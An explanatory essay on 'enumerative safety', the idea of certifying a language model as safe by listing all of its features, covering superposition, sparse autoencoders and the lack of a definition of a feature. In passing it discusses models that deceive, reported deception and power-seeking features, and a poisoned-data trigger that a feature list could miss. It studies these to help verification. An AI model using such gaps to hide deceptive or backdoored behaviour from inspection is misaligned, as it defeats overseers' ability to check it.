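# Enumerative safety: can an AI model be certified safe by listing all of its features?

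## What is enumerative safety and where did the idea come from?

Enumerative safety is a proposal for showing that an AI model is safe by listing all of its features, the units with which it computes. Researchers would use the complete list to guarantee that the model will never deceive people or do other dangerous things. The proposal belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that aims "to completely specify a neural network's computation", according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

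Enumerative safety is appealing because a tester can run a model on a million prompts and still be uncertain how it will respond to the next one, whereas a list of every feature the model uses would apply to every prompt. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could make such a list. They also have no agreed definition of a feature, so it is unclear what would make the list complete.

### Neurons, features and circuits

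A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes many numbers called activations, which researchers treat as vectors. For example, 512 activations form a point in a 512-dimensional space. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, one such vector per token runs through the whole network and is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

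Much of the model's computation happens in its feed-forward layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and uses a second matrix to write the result back into the residual stream. (One common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.) *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "neurons" for the hidden units that hold the numbers just after the nonlinear function. Its reason for doing so matters for listing a model's features, because it concerns which units are likely to be meaningful. An engineer could rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights around it without changing the model's behavior, so there is no special reason to expect any axis of that space to mean something. Neurons can't be freely rotated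 in this way because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Researchers therefore say that neurons form a "privileged basis". The largest model in the study, Pythia 6.9B, has about 524,000 neurons.

A feature is, loosely, a unit of what the network represents or computes, such as "this text is French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions without committing firmly to any. They were more confident that a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space. If two features are active with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are their directions. The well-known evidence comes from the vectors that models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". A neuron that responds to exactly one feature is a special case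 in which the feature's direction lies along an axis.

A circuit is a set of features or neurons, connected by weights, that together carry out a computation. For example, two neurons can compute an absolute value. One computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, the other computes $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, and the outgoing weights add the results. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this task and found this circuit in them.

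Some neurons do correspond to single features. Gurnee and colleagues found one in a Pythia model that activates on the word "return" only when the text is code in the programming language Go. When they fixed a single "French" neuron at zero in the smallest Pythia model, the model's prediction loss rose by 8% on average on French text and barely rose on other text. But the same model has a neuron that activates on "prime factors", on the fragment "International Coven", and on a huge variety of other unrelated phrases. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. A researcher who looked only at the twenty texts that activate the neuron most would miss nearly all of this variety.

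### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a network can store two features with non-negative strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ in a single number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, then read the first back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, both readings are exactly right. If both are 0.8, then $h = 0$ and both features are lost. The scheme fails only when the features are active together, so it works well for rare features. If each is active independently on one token in a thousand, it fails on about one token in a million.

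Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn such trade-offs in training. They trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, the network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. Another experiment showed that networks can also compute with features in superposition. Networks with 40 neurons were trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and when the features were rare enough, the networks handled more than 40 of them.

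The finding is secure in those toy networks because the experimenters put the features in themselves and knew how many there were. The features of real language models aren't known in advance, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Gurnee and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence. They found three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model that all activate on "social security". Each also activates on many other things, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This shows one feature spread over several polysemantic neurons, but proving superposition would require counting more features than neurons. Instead of a count, they offered the plausibility argument that GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than the roughly 5 million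 neurons it has.

### From activations to a dictionary

If features lie along overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise this loss:

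$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is one activation vector from the language model. The vector $\mathbf{c} = \text{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$ holds one coefficient per dictionary entry, and training sets the matrix $M$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$. Each row of $M$, written $\mathbf{f}_i$, is a dictionary entry and defines a direction. The reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i \mathbf{f}_i$, is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its coefficient. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second term is the sum of the coefficients, none of which can be negative, multiplied by a number $\alpha$ that the experimenter picks. This penalty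 pushes most coefficients to zero. Every entry has length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the entries longer and the coefficients smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues ran small Pythia models over web text, saved between 5 and 50 million activation vectors, and trained an autoencoder on them in under an hour on one graphics processor. The experimenter chooses the number of entries in advance, as a multiple of the number of dimensions. Training produces a list of unnamed directions. To label them, the team had GPT-4 read passages on which an entry was active and write a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". A second model then used the description to predict the entry's activity on other passages, and the entry's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average, the entries scored well above neurons and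 other alternatives in the early layers but had little advantage by the last layer.

The team also traced connections between entries. They took a late-layer entry that is active inside parentheses and promotes a closing parenthesis, switched off entries in the previous layer, and recorded which removals weakened it. They repeated this layer by layer to build a circuit of dictionary entries. A dictionary entry is still only a candidate feature, and the loss does not measure meaning or danger.

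### A universal quantifier over features

The proposal to use a full list of features for safety is older than these dictionaries. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed it in 2022 in a section of *Toy Models of Superposition* headed "The Strategic Picture of Superposition". They wanted confidence that a model would never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate", but said it was unclear how anyone might show this. They suggested enumerating all of the model's features, which would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation".

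The statement "This model contains no circuit of such-and-such a kind" has a universal quantifier, the logical term for "for all", because it is true only if every combination of units in the network fails to form such a circuit. Finding ten thousand harmless features does not establish it if another thousand remain unexamined. Elhage and colleagues called the ability to enumerate features "a significant step towards" statements of this sort, which is a weaker claim than saying the list would settle them.

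They thought a complete list of features could also help find "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody has thought to look for. A tester needs some idea of a failure before designing a test for it, but someone working through the whole list would come across the responsible feature anyway, provided they recognised it. They wrote that the list would "fully cover network behavior, in a sense", but did not explain in what sense.

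A footnote to this passage changes the proposal a good deal. The obvious use of a complete list is to report that it contains no "deceptive behavior" feature. Elhage and colleagues said that this "isn't quite what we want", since they expect any model that has to represent the world to represent bad behaviour too. A model that can summarise a novel about a swindler needs some representation of swindling. They thought a subtler claim might be possible, namely that all the "deceptive behavior" features take no part in circuits X, Y and Z. Write $F$ for the complete list and $D(f)$ for "feature $f$ represents deceptive behaviour", and the two claims come apart:

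- the simple claim: for all $f$ in $F$, not $D(f)$;
- the better claim: for all $f$ in $F$, if $D(f)$, then $f$ takes no part in circuits X, Y or Z.

Both claims require all of $F$. The better claim also requires a correct label for every entry, a map of the circuits, and someone to specify which circuits matter. Elhage and colleagues did not specify what X, Y and Z stand for. One candidate might be the circuitry that selects what the model tells its user, but they say in the footnote only that such claims "may be possible".

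Later findings support the reason for the change. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has features for deception, power seeking and dangerous information, and that these features influence the model's output. Under the simple claim, the model would fail certification because it has these features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* instead warns against drawing conclusions about danger from their mere existence, and suggests that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits they take part in.

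### Why superposition was the obstacle

In a network with a privileged basis and no superposition, the features would be the neurons. The architecture fixes the neurons, so anyone could list them all and would then have a complete list of features. Elhage and colleagues pointed to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, as a place where individual neurons do seem to correspond to features.

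Without superposition, a researcher could list features one at a time, even where there is no privileged basis, as in the residual stream. They would find an interpretable direction, subtract it from the activations, and look for the next direction in what remained. Superposition spoils this method because feature directions overlap, so subtracting one feature also removes part of any feature that overlaps with it.

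Listing all of a model's features would also make it possible to undo superposition. A researcher who knew all the feature directions could use compressed sensing, a mathematical technique for recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to convert the model's activations into those of a larger imaginary network with one neuron for each feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore treated listing the features and undoing superposition as one problem, and used the term "solution to superposition" for any method that achieved either one.

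They saw three routes. The first is to train models that have no superposition, for example by penalising hidden activity during training. This is easy in toy models, but it would be expected to harm a language model's performance badly, because superposition helps most with rare features and language models have an enormous number of them. (For example, models know of several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.) The second is to take an ordinary model and look for the feature directions afterwards, which is what a sparse autoencoder attempts. The third is to combine the two by training a model with less superposition, so that the search is easier. They believed that all three would work for toy models but "begin to look very difficult" for modern language models. They also argued that claims about safety need accounts of the features "that hold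 for the full distribution (and off distribution)", not just for some narrow kind of text.

### Olah's essay and the name

Chris Olah, the corresponding author of the 2022 paper, returned to the idea in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, May 2023). He starts with the kind of claim one would like to be able to make, such as "a model will never lie", and observes that machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution of inputs. "Never" concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any the model has encountered. Olah thought such claims might be slightly easier to establish if only "deliberate" failures counted, but added that it was very unclear how to capture that notion.

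Olah suggested that a complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over" and so get at all of a model's behaviour "in some sense". This keeps the hedge from 2022 and adds the condition that researchers would have to solve scalability as well as superposition. A large model has millions of neurons and probably many more features, too many to read one at a time. Olah hoped that features come in families, like an image model's curve detectors, which differ only in orientation. A person could then understand the list through its organisation, as with a large database. A possible fallback was to have another AI read the list, but someone would then have to trust that AI.

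In the essay, Olah calls the plan a "vague, highly speculative idea" with "a significant chance of not working", but also the "north star" of the team's research at the time.

The phrase "enumerative safety" had entered the research literature by September 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues used it at the end of a paper. They described an "ambitious dream" in which researchers would list every feature of a model, use the list to explain the model's computation in terms people can understand, and so obtain "a guarantee" against dangerous behaviours such as deception. They credited the idea to Elhage and colleagues, whose 2022 paper used the weaker phrase "significant step towards". Cunningham and colleagues did not claim to provide a guarantee themselves. They hoped their technique was a step in that direction, but reported that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in a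 layer's activations.

The phrase was already in use by August 2023, when *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) attributed it to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and co-author of the sparse probing study. The post led to a public debate a month later, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Segerie describes the idea as enumerating all features and inspecting them "for features related to dangerous capabilities or intentions", which is close to the simple claim that the 2022 footnote had set aside. Segerie also read Olah's essay as the same plan put in terms of circuits. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a section of an AI safety textbook, has since presented enumerative safety as a standard idea with standard objections.

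Segerie thought the strategy was "doomed from the start" and argued that a feature that looks like a gun may show only that the model can recognise guns. This counts against inspecting features one at a time, but much less against the footnote's claim about circuits. Segerie also objected that the feature, the field's central notion, "seems to be intrinsically fuzzy and is still not defined". This objection applies to every version of the strategy, because each begins with a list of all the features.

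## Why does a claim to have listed every feature need a definition of a feature?

Segerie's objection that nobody has defined a feature would not trouble most scientists, because research often starts from a rough idea and reaches a definition later. Elhage and colleagues left the definition open on purpose. They thought it "probably important to not prematurely attach to a definition", and cited a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos about the value of rethinking definitions during research.

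A safety certificate is an argument that a model will not show a stated behaviour on any input in a stated range. If a premise contains a word with no settled meaning, nobody can check whether the premise is true. "Feature" still has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says the word is used for neurons, directions in activation space and the nodes of circuits, and attributes the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists "the ontology question" among the field's open problems.

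### The certificate as an argument

Elhage and colleagues sketched the plan without setting it out step by step. A reconstruction needs at least these premises:

1. F is the set of the model's features.
2. The list contains every member of F.
3. Everything the model does runs through F.
4. Inspectors have rightly judged each entry on the list dangerous or harmless.
5. If F has no dangerous member, or if no dangerous member of F takes part in the relevant circuits, the behaviour cannot occur.

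Suppose the inspectors find no dangerous entry, or none in those circuits. By premise 2, no dangerous feature has escaped them, and by premise 5 the behaviour cannot occur. Premise 3 rules out behaviour that comes from something other than features, and without it there would be little reason to believe premise 5. (Premise 5 could still be false even if premise 3 is true, but that is a question about how models work and not about what "feature" means.)

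A definition can supply a membership condition, which determines whether something is a feature, and a sameness rule, which determines whether two candidates are the same feature. Chemists likewise have to know whether a powder is an element and whether two powders are the same element.

Premises 1 and 3 both need a membership condition. Without one, "the set of the model's features" in premise 1 doesn't pick out any particular set. Premise 3 needs one because whether everything runs through F depends on what is in F. But premise 3 doesn't need a sameness rule, because a set of parts that covers the whole computation still covers it if we count two of the parts as one.

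Premise 2 needs both, because checking that a list contains every feature requires knowing what should be there and whether an entry is the feature in question or only a similar one. To compare dictionaries of different sizes, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, had to choose a rule for when two entries count as the same. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An entry in the larger dictionary counted as new if its similarity to every entry in the smaller one fell below a threshold. After some exploratory analysis, they set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, and at 0.4 for one of Google's Gemma models. This was reasonable for an experiment, but with a lower threshold, fewer features would have counted as missing from the smaller dictionary.

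Premise 4 seems to need neither. An inspector can judge the entry for "legal terms" without a theory of what else counts as a feature. The judgement may be hard, but not for lack of a definition. Premise 5 reuses F from premise 1 and requires nothing new.

Inspectors can judge only the entries on the list, and whether any of them is dangerous can depend on how the list divides up the model.

### Six entries or nine

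Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a simple example of this problem of division in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). A model represents coloured shapes by adding a colour vector to a shape vector. There are three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). To make this concrete, give each of the six its own axis, in that order. A red square is then

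$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{s} = (1,0,0,0,0,0) + (0,0,0,0,1,0) = (1,0,0,0,1,0).$$

One dictionary for this model has six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape. It rebuilds every activation exactly, with two entries active at a time. Another dictionary has nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, such as $\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{s}$ for red squares. It also rebuilds every activation exactly, but with one entry active at a time.

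Suppose only red squares are dangerous. Real dangers can also come from a combination of things that are harmless separately. For example, even an honest model needs to represent that a statement is false, and to represent which statement it is about to make. Neither is alarming alone, but lying involves both for the same statement.

Two inspectors examine the same network. One uses the six-entry list, reads "red", "green", "blue", "circle", "square" and "triangle", and correctly judges each one harmless. The other uses the nine-entry list, finds "red square" on it, and refuses to certify the model. Neither has mislabelled anything, and the reconstruction error is zero for both lists, so they can't use it to choose between them. Elhage and colleagues' more careful claim about circuits has the same problem. If the six-entry list has no dangerous entries, it is trivially true that none of its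 dangerous entries takes part in any circuit.

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder is lower for the nine-entry list, but for a reason unrelated to safety or to how the model works. The loss penalises the sum of the coefficients, and every entry must have length one. With six entries, the coefficients for a red square sum to $1 + 1 = 2$. With nine, red squares have their own entry, $(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$, with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. An autoencoder with room for nine entries will therefore tend to learn the combinations. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) made the general version of this argument, that the penalty pushes autoencoders towards entries for common combinations over entries for the individual features.

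Experimenters can also influence the outcome by choosing how many entries may be active at once. If they allow only one, the six-entry list can't rebuild a red square. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that autoencoders mix correlated features together when this number is too low or too high, and learn the correct features only when it is right. This advice is useful if there is a fact about which features are correct. In a toy model there can be, because the experimenters can put the features in themselves. For a real model, Gemma-2-2b, the paper's evidence was that its preferred number matched peak performance on sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few entries predict known properties of a text. An entry for "red square" could also do well on such a test if the property to predict was being a red square.

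### What the later layers do

A researcher might notice that a model's activations differ between a red circle and a red square in the same way as they do between a blue circle and a blue square. This suggests that the model represents colour and shape separately. But the activations would have this pattern whether or not the rest of the network used it, so it is natural to check whether the later layers do.

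They do provide some evidence. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) discussed Thorpe's 1989 example of a network with one neuron for every combination of colour and shape. Olah pointed out that a single neuron in the next layer could fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. In Smith's network, no single neuron can do the equivalent. Let $R$, $B$, $C$ and $S$ be the amounts that red, blue, circle and square add to a later neuron's input, and let the neuron fire when the total exceeds $\theta$. Firing for red circles and blue squares requires $R + C > \theta$ and $B + S > \theta$, so $R + B + C + S > 2\theta$. Not firing for red squares or blue circles requires $R + S \le \theta$ and $B + C \le \theta$, so the same sum can be at most $2\theta$, which is a contradiction. The nine-entry list is therefore misleading, because the network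 doesn't have nine independent units to work with.

This favours the six-entry list, but not conclusively, because a later neuron can easily pick out one combination. For example, a neuron that applies a ReLU to $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{x} - 1$ outputs $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ for a red square. It outputs 0 for everything else, including a red circle or a blue square.

So the right list depends on which of these things the network actually does:

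- The later layers may use colour and shape separately. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) discusses this case with two colours and two shapes, and calls colour and shape the model's "true features". An autoencoder would nonetheless learn the four combinations.
- A later neuron may detect red squares. The network then has a unit for the dangerous combination, and an inspector who lists the features of every layer will find it. The full list has seven entries, since nothing in the network singles out the other eight combinations.
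- The combination may matter without any neuron detecting it. Suppose red adds 1 to the score of a harmful output and square adds 1, and the output wins only if its score is above 1.5. The model then misbehaves for red squares and for nothing else, but the only units on the way to the output are "red" and "square".

In the third case, it isn't obvious whether "red square" is a feature. A commenter on Smith's post said that evaluating the claims rigorously would require a more specific definition of "feature". The definition offered in reply was a direction in activation space "with a specific function in the model". This gives clear answers in the first two cases. In the third, the direction $\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{s}$ has an effect on the output that neither part has alone, and someone would have to decide whether that effect counts as a function.

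Looking at later layers is still better than looking at reconstruction error, because part of the question can then be tested by experiment: one can change red to blue inside the network and see what changes downstream. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and distinguishing the information a network represents from the information it uses. They describe the features that autoencoders learn as "underdetermined" when taken as mechanisms, because the model's activity can be decomposed into features in more than one way.

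### How chemists learned to count the gaps

Chemists once had a similar problem with their list of elements. Mendeleev left gaps in the periodic table he published in 1869 and predicted the elements that would fill them. But he ordered the elements mainly by atomic weight, which rises in uneven steps and puts a few pairs, such as cobalt and nickel, in the wrong order. Nobody could say how many elements belonged between two neighbours. This was a particular problem for the rare earths, which chemists struggled to separate because they are so alike.

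In 1913 and 1914, the physicist Henry Moseley measured the X-rays that different elements give off. The square root of the frequency rose in nearly equal steps from each element to the next, and Moseley concluded that the frequency depended on a whole number, the electric charge of the nucleus. That number provided a sameness rule, because two samples with the same number are the same element. It also showed where elements should exist, since every whole number from 13 (aluminium) to 79 (gold) had to have one. *Who Got Moseley's Prize?* (Trimble and Mainz, 2017) quotes an early history of chemistry that credits Moseley with showing "exactly the number of new elements whose discovery may be expected".

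Moseley counted three gaps, but there were four, at 43, 61, 72 and 75. Trimble and Mainz explain that he had counted thulium twice, which pushed ytterbium and lutetium up by one place each and made number 72 look occupied. Mistaking one element for two had hidden a missing element. Having a definition of an element didn't prevent the mistake, but it meant there was a right answer to how many were missing, and Moseley soon corrected the count.

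Olah and his colleagues had hoped for something like this table. In a 2020 passage that Olah quotes in *Interpretability Dreams*, they wrote that if the same features turned up in every model, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". The comparison was about features recurring across models, for which there is some evidence in image models. But recurrence isn't enough to show that a list is complete. Chemists knew long before Moseley that gold is the same everywhere, but they still couldn't tell how many elements were missing from the table.

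Moseley could identify missing elements because atomic numbers are whole numbers, so a missing element leaves a gap in the series. Features may never allow the same check, because some seem to vary continuously, as curve detectors do with the angle of the curve. Even if researchers agreed on a good definition of a feature, they might have no numbered series in which to look for gaps. The claim to have listed every feature would then have a definite meaning, but they would need other evidence that it was true.

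### Can a certificate do without a definition?

The simplest way for a team to avoid the problem is to define a feature as an entry in its own dictionary, which makes the list complete by definition. This is legitimate, and a network's own neurons are a serious candidate for such a list because the architecture fixes them in advance. But the argument's other premises may then fail. If the dictionary leaves some reconstruction error, not everything runs through its entries, and premise 3 is false. Even if the dictionary covers everything, the danger may not be visible in any single entry, just as a libel in a book isn't visible in any single letter.

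Stipulating a definition can also fail in the opposite way. A dictionary could have one entry for every activation vector in the dataset and rebuild each vector exactly, with one entry active at a time. Inspecting every entry would show which activations had occurred during testing but not what new inputs might produce, so the inspection would amount to ordinary testing.

A more promising idea is to replace the definition with a reliable test. People could recognise gold well before anyone could say what it is, and perhaps researchers can recognise features in the same way. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* offers one version of this idea. It asks for features that are a property of the model's weights and that one can recognise without the full dataset. Toy models have such features, but the post leaves open whether the entries of sparse autoencoders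 qualify.

A certificate would require more of such a test than everyday research does. The test would have to identify every genuine feature, and researchers would need a way to apply it to every candidate, though even a two-dimensional space contains infinitely many directions. A test that gave the right answer for every possible candidate would be a membership condition. It would be a procedure, which premise 2 allows, so this reply does show that a certificate could do without a verbal definition.

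It doesn't show how anyone would know that the test was right. Researchers can compare the test's results with the features they put into a toy model, but in a language model they have nothing to compare them with, and tests can disagree. Two tests disagreed in this way about element 72. In 1911 the chemist Georges Urbain reported a new element, celtium, on the strength of its visible spectrum. Moseley examined a sample in 1914 and agreed that the visible spectrum was very definite, but he didn't find the X-ray lines that element 72 should have. He concluded that celtium was a mixture of known elements. Urbain replied that the lines were only too faint to see. The dispute lasted until 1922, when Coster and Hevesy found the real element 72, now called hafnium, in a different part of the table. The atomic number didn't end the dispute immediately, but because of it both sides were arguing about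 whether Urbain's sample had the X-ray lines of element 72. If two tests for features disagreed about "red square", researchers would have no such number to refer to.

Another reply is that researchers should make the list as fine as possible, because a fine list contains every coarser one. This is partly true. In the coloured-shapes example, the inspector with nine entries can recover "red" by adding up the entries for red circles, red squares and red triangles. That inspector therefore has everything that the inspector with six entries has, and also sees the danger.

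It is hard to know when to stop listing combinations. Adding three sizes to the example gives 27 combinations. With 20 attributes of three values each, there are 60 individual values and about 3.5 billion combinations, most of which may never occur. If the inspectors stop at pairs, they may miss a dangerous combination of three. A rule about which combinations to include would again be a membership condition.

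It is also unclear which list is finer. The nine-entry list is finer in the sense that "red square" is a narrower category than "red", but the six-entry list is finer in the sense that "red" is a smaller part from which "red square" can be built. Sometimes neither list is finer throughout. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine activations that lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An autoencoder divides the curve into 500 segments, while the model computes with 100 directions. Those directions are coarser than the autoencoder's entries over most of the curve but much finer in a few places that matter. The 500 entries would therefore leave out the distinctions that the model relies on most.

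Learned dictionaries also show what *A is for Absorption* (Chanin and colleagues, 2025) calls feature absorption, in which a general entry fails to fire in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific entry fires instead. For example, an entry for mathematics might not fire on algebra because algebra has its own entry. A finer dictionary therefore may not keep the broader features intact when it adds narrower ones.

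### "There is one" and "there is none"

Researchers need a definition of a feature to claim that a model has no feature of a certain kind. Showing this is much harder than showing that a model has some feature, which they do all the time without a definition.

Ordinary software has the same asymmetry. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) sets it out in logical notation. Write $\mathsf{Viol}(P, x, n)$ for "program $P$, run on input $x$ for $n$ steps, has broken its safety rule". Anyone can check this for a particular input and number of steps by running the program. Then

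$$\text{unsafe:}\quad \exists x\, \exists n\; \mathsf{Viol}(P,x,n) \qquad\qquad \text{safe:}\quad \forall x\, \forall n\; \neg\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,n).$$

A single bad run proves that the program is unsafe, but good runs can't prove that it is safe, however many there are, because the next input may cause a bad one. The paper cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who pointed out in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

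Enumerative safety involves checking all of a model's features instead of all its inputs. There might be few enough features to check, whereas the program has too many inputs. But while everyone knows what counts as an input to the program, there is no agreed definition of what counts as a feature.

A claim that a model has a dangerous feature depends little on exactly what counts as a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found directions for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, and these would count as features under most definitions anyone is likely to propose. To claim that a model has no dangerous feature, however, an inspector has to settle every borderline case. An inspector who hasn't decided whether combinations are features can't say that the coloured-shapes model has no dangerous feature, even after examining every colour and every shape.

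Even a claim that a model has a particular feature needs some definition of a feature. Olah gives the example of an image model with a detector for dog heads. The layer just before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a classifier trained on that layer can use them to predict dog heads very accurately. A researcher might then report a dog-head feature in that layer, although Olah thinks the layer is not best understood as having one. A mistaken report of this kind usually does little harm to safety because it just leads to some extra investigation, whereas a mistaken report that a model has no dangerous feature could lead someone to deploy the model.

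### Complete lists and correct lists

The coloured-shapes example also shows that "we have listed all the features" conflates completeness with correctness. A list is complete if it includes everything that meets the definition of a feature. It is correct if its entries are the units the model computes with, divided and labelled correctly.

A list of features can be correct or complete without being both. In the version of the model whose later layers use colour and shape separately, a list containing only "red", "green", "circle" and "square" is correct but incomplete. If a feature is defined as a combination of a colour and a shape, the nine-entry list is complete, since it omits nothing the model represents. It is still incorrect, because the model doesn't compute with combinations.

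Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a case in which an incorrect list is harder to spot. Ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer uses only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, the one that gives the approximation. Many sets of ten directions would rebuild the activations exactly, but most don't include that direction. A list made from one of these sets would have no reconstruction error, yet it would omit the only direction the next layer uses.

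Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members can't be divided further. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist. A certificate would be easier to write if they did, but a set that isn't canonical could be enough.

A claim to have listed every feature needs a rule for what counts as a feature, which can be a sentence or a procedure. The rule must be clear about anything that dangerous behaviour might depend on, but it can be vague about the rest. For example, if researchers disagree about whether a constant offset in the activations is a feature, they can leave the question open as long as nothing dangerous could depend on the offset.

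The condition doesn't have to be the only reasonable one. Inspectors could use several definitions and merge the lists, because extra entries don't make a list any less complete. But merging would cause false alarms. In the example of the coloured shapes, the merged list would contain "red square" for any model that can tell colours and shapes apart, including harmless ones. To tell harmless models from dangerous ones, the inspectors would have to find out how each model uses the combination.

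A rule for deciding whether two entries are the same feature is needed only in some cases. If two nearly identical entries are both harmless, it doesn't matter whether they are one feature or two. The rule is needed when the evidence for completeness is a count, as it was for Moseley, or a comparison between two lists, as it was for Leask and colleagues. It is also needed when dividing the model into features differently would change the safety verdict.

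No definition of a feature can guarantee that the labels are right or that premises 3 and 5 are true, because that depends on the particular model. But the labels and premises are about the model's features, so a team that claimed to have listed every feature would first have to state its membership condition, meaning what counts as a feature. It would then have to explain why nothing that fails this condition could produce the behaviour it was ruling out.

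## Which definitions of a feature exist, and would any of them support a complete list?

The literature contains at least nine definitions of a feature. To support a complete list, a definition would have to determine what counts as a feature and how many features a model has, so that inspectors could tell when they had finished. The features it identifies would also have to account for everything the model does.

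### Three definitions from *Toy Models of Superposition*

Elhage and colleagues had reservations about all three of their working definitions.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. It is unambiguous, and a list of all such functions would leave nothing out, because all of a model's activations are functions of its input. But the list would be far too long to write out. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are $2^{50257}$ yes-or-no functions of a single token. The list would also be the same for every model with that vocabulary, since a function exists whether or not a model computes it. Elhage and colleagues objected that the features researchers observe seem special. The same ones form reliably in different models, and they look like basic abstractions. For example, "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car"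 seem to be mixtures of them.

The second definition, which is still in use, is that a feature is a property people can understand. Barez and colleagues apply the word to any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, and they expect that strengthening or suppressing the representation will change the related behaviour. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts a similar test for dictionary entries as a working hypothesis. An entry must respond reliably to a concept in the input, and manipulating the entry must change the same concept in the output.

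Such tests can check one proposed feature at a time, but they can't establish how many features to expect. For example, "day of the week" could count as one concept or seven. The definition also excludes anything people don't understand. Elhage and colleagues suggested that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on an important chemical structure that chemists have yet to recognise. This omission is serious for safety because the complete list was meant partly to reveal dangers that nobody had thought of. A list could be complete under this definition even if the model did something dangerous with a representation that nobody could name.

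Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a third definition in mind, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. A footnote calls this "trickier than it seems". Spelled out, a property $f$ is a feature if

$$\exists N\;\forall n \ge N:\ \text{networks of size } n \text{ reliably dedicate a neuron to } f.$$

Each feature has its own threshold $N$, the network size above which it gets its own neuron, and there may be no single size that is large enough for all of them. Elhage and colleagues thought that even arbitrarily large networks could keep a large fraction of their features in superposition, although any particular feature should eventually get its own neuron if features differ in importance. They often imagined an infinite number of features whose importance falls towards zero, and a list of those could never be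 finished. They found the definition helpful for confirming that something is a feature, as with curve detectors, which appear in many image models above a certain size, but not for the much more common case of features that researchers have only hypothesised or seen in superposition.

The definition also poses a problem for certification because it depends on networks other than the one under inspection. Suppose an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves whenever it reads a certain phrase. Nothing in clean data would lead a larger network to dedicate a neuron to that phrase, so the trigger would not be a feature. If the larger network must instead have the same training data, the definition has to specify that data, and perhaps the task and architecture too. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* distinguishes a strong claim, that all models converge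 on the same basic units, from a weak claim, that models converge only when their task, data and architecture are alike. Unless the strong claim is true, "a sufficiently large network" doesn't refer to anything definite.

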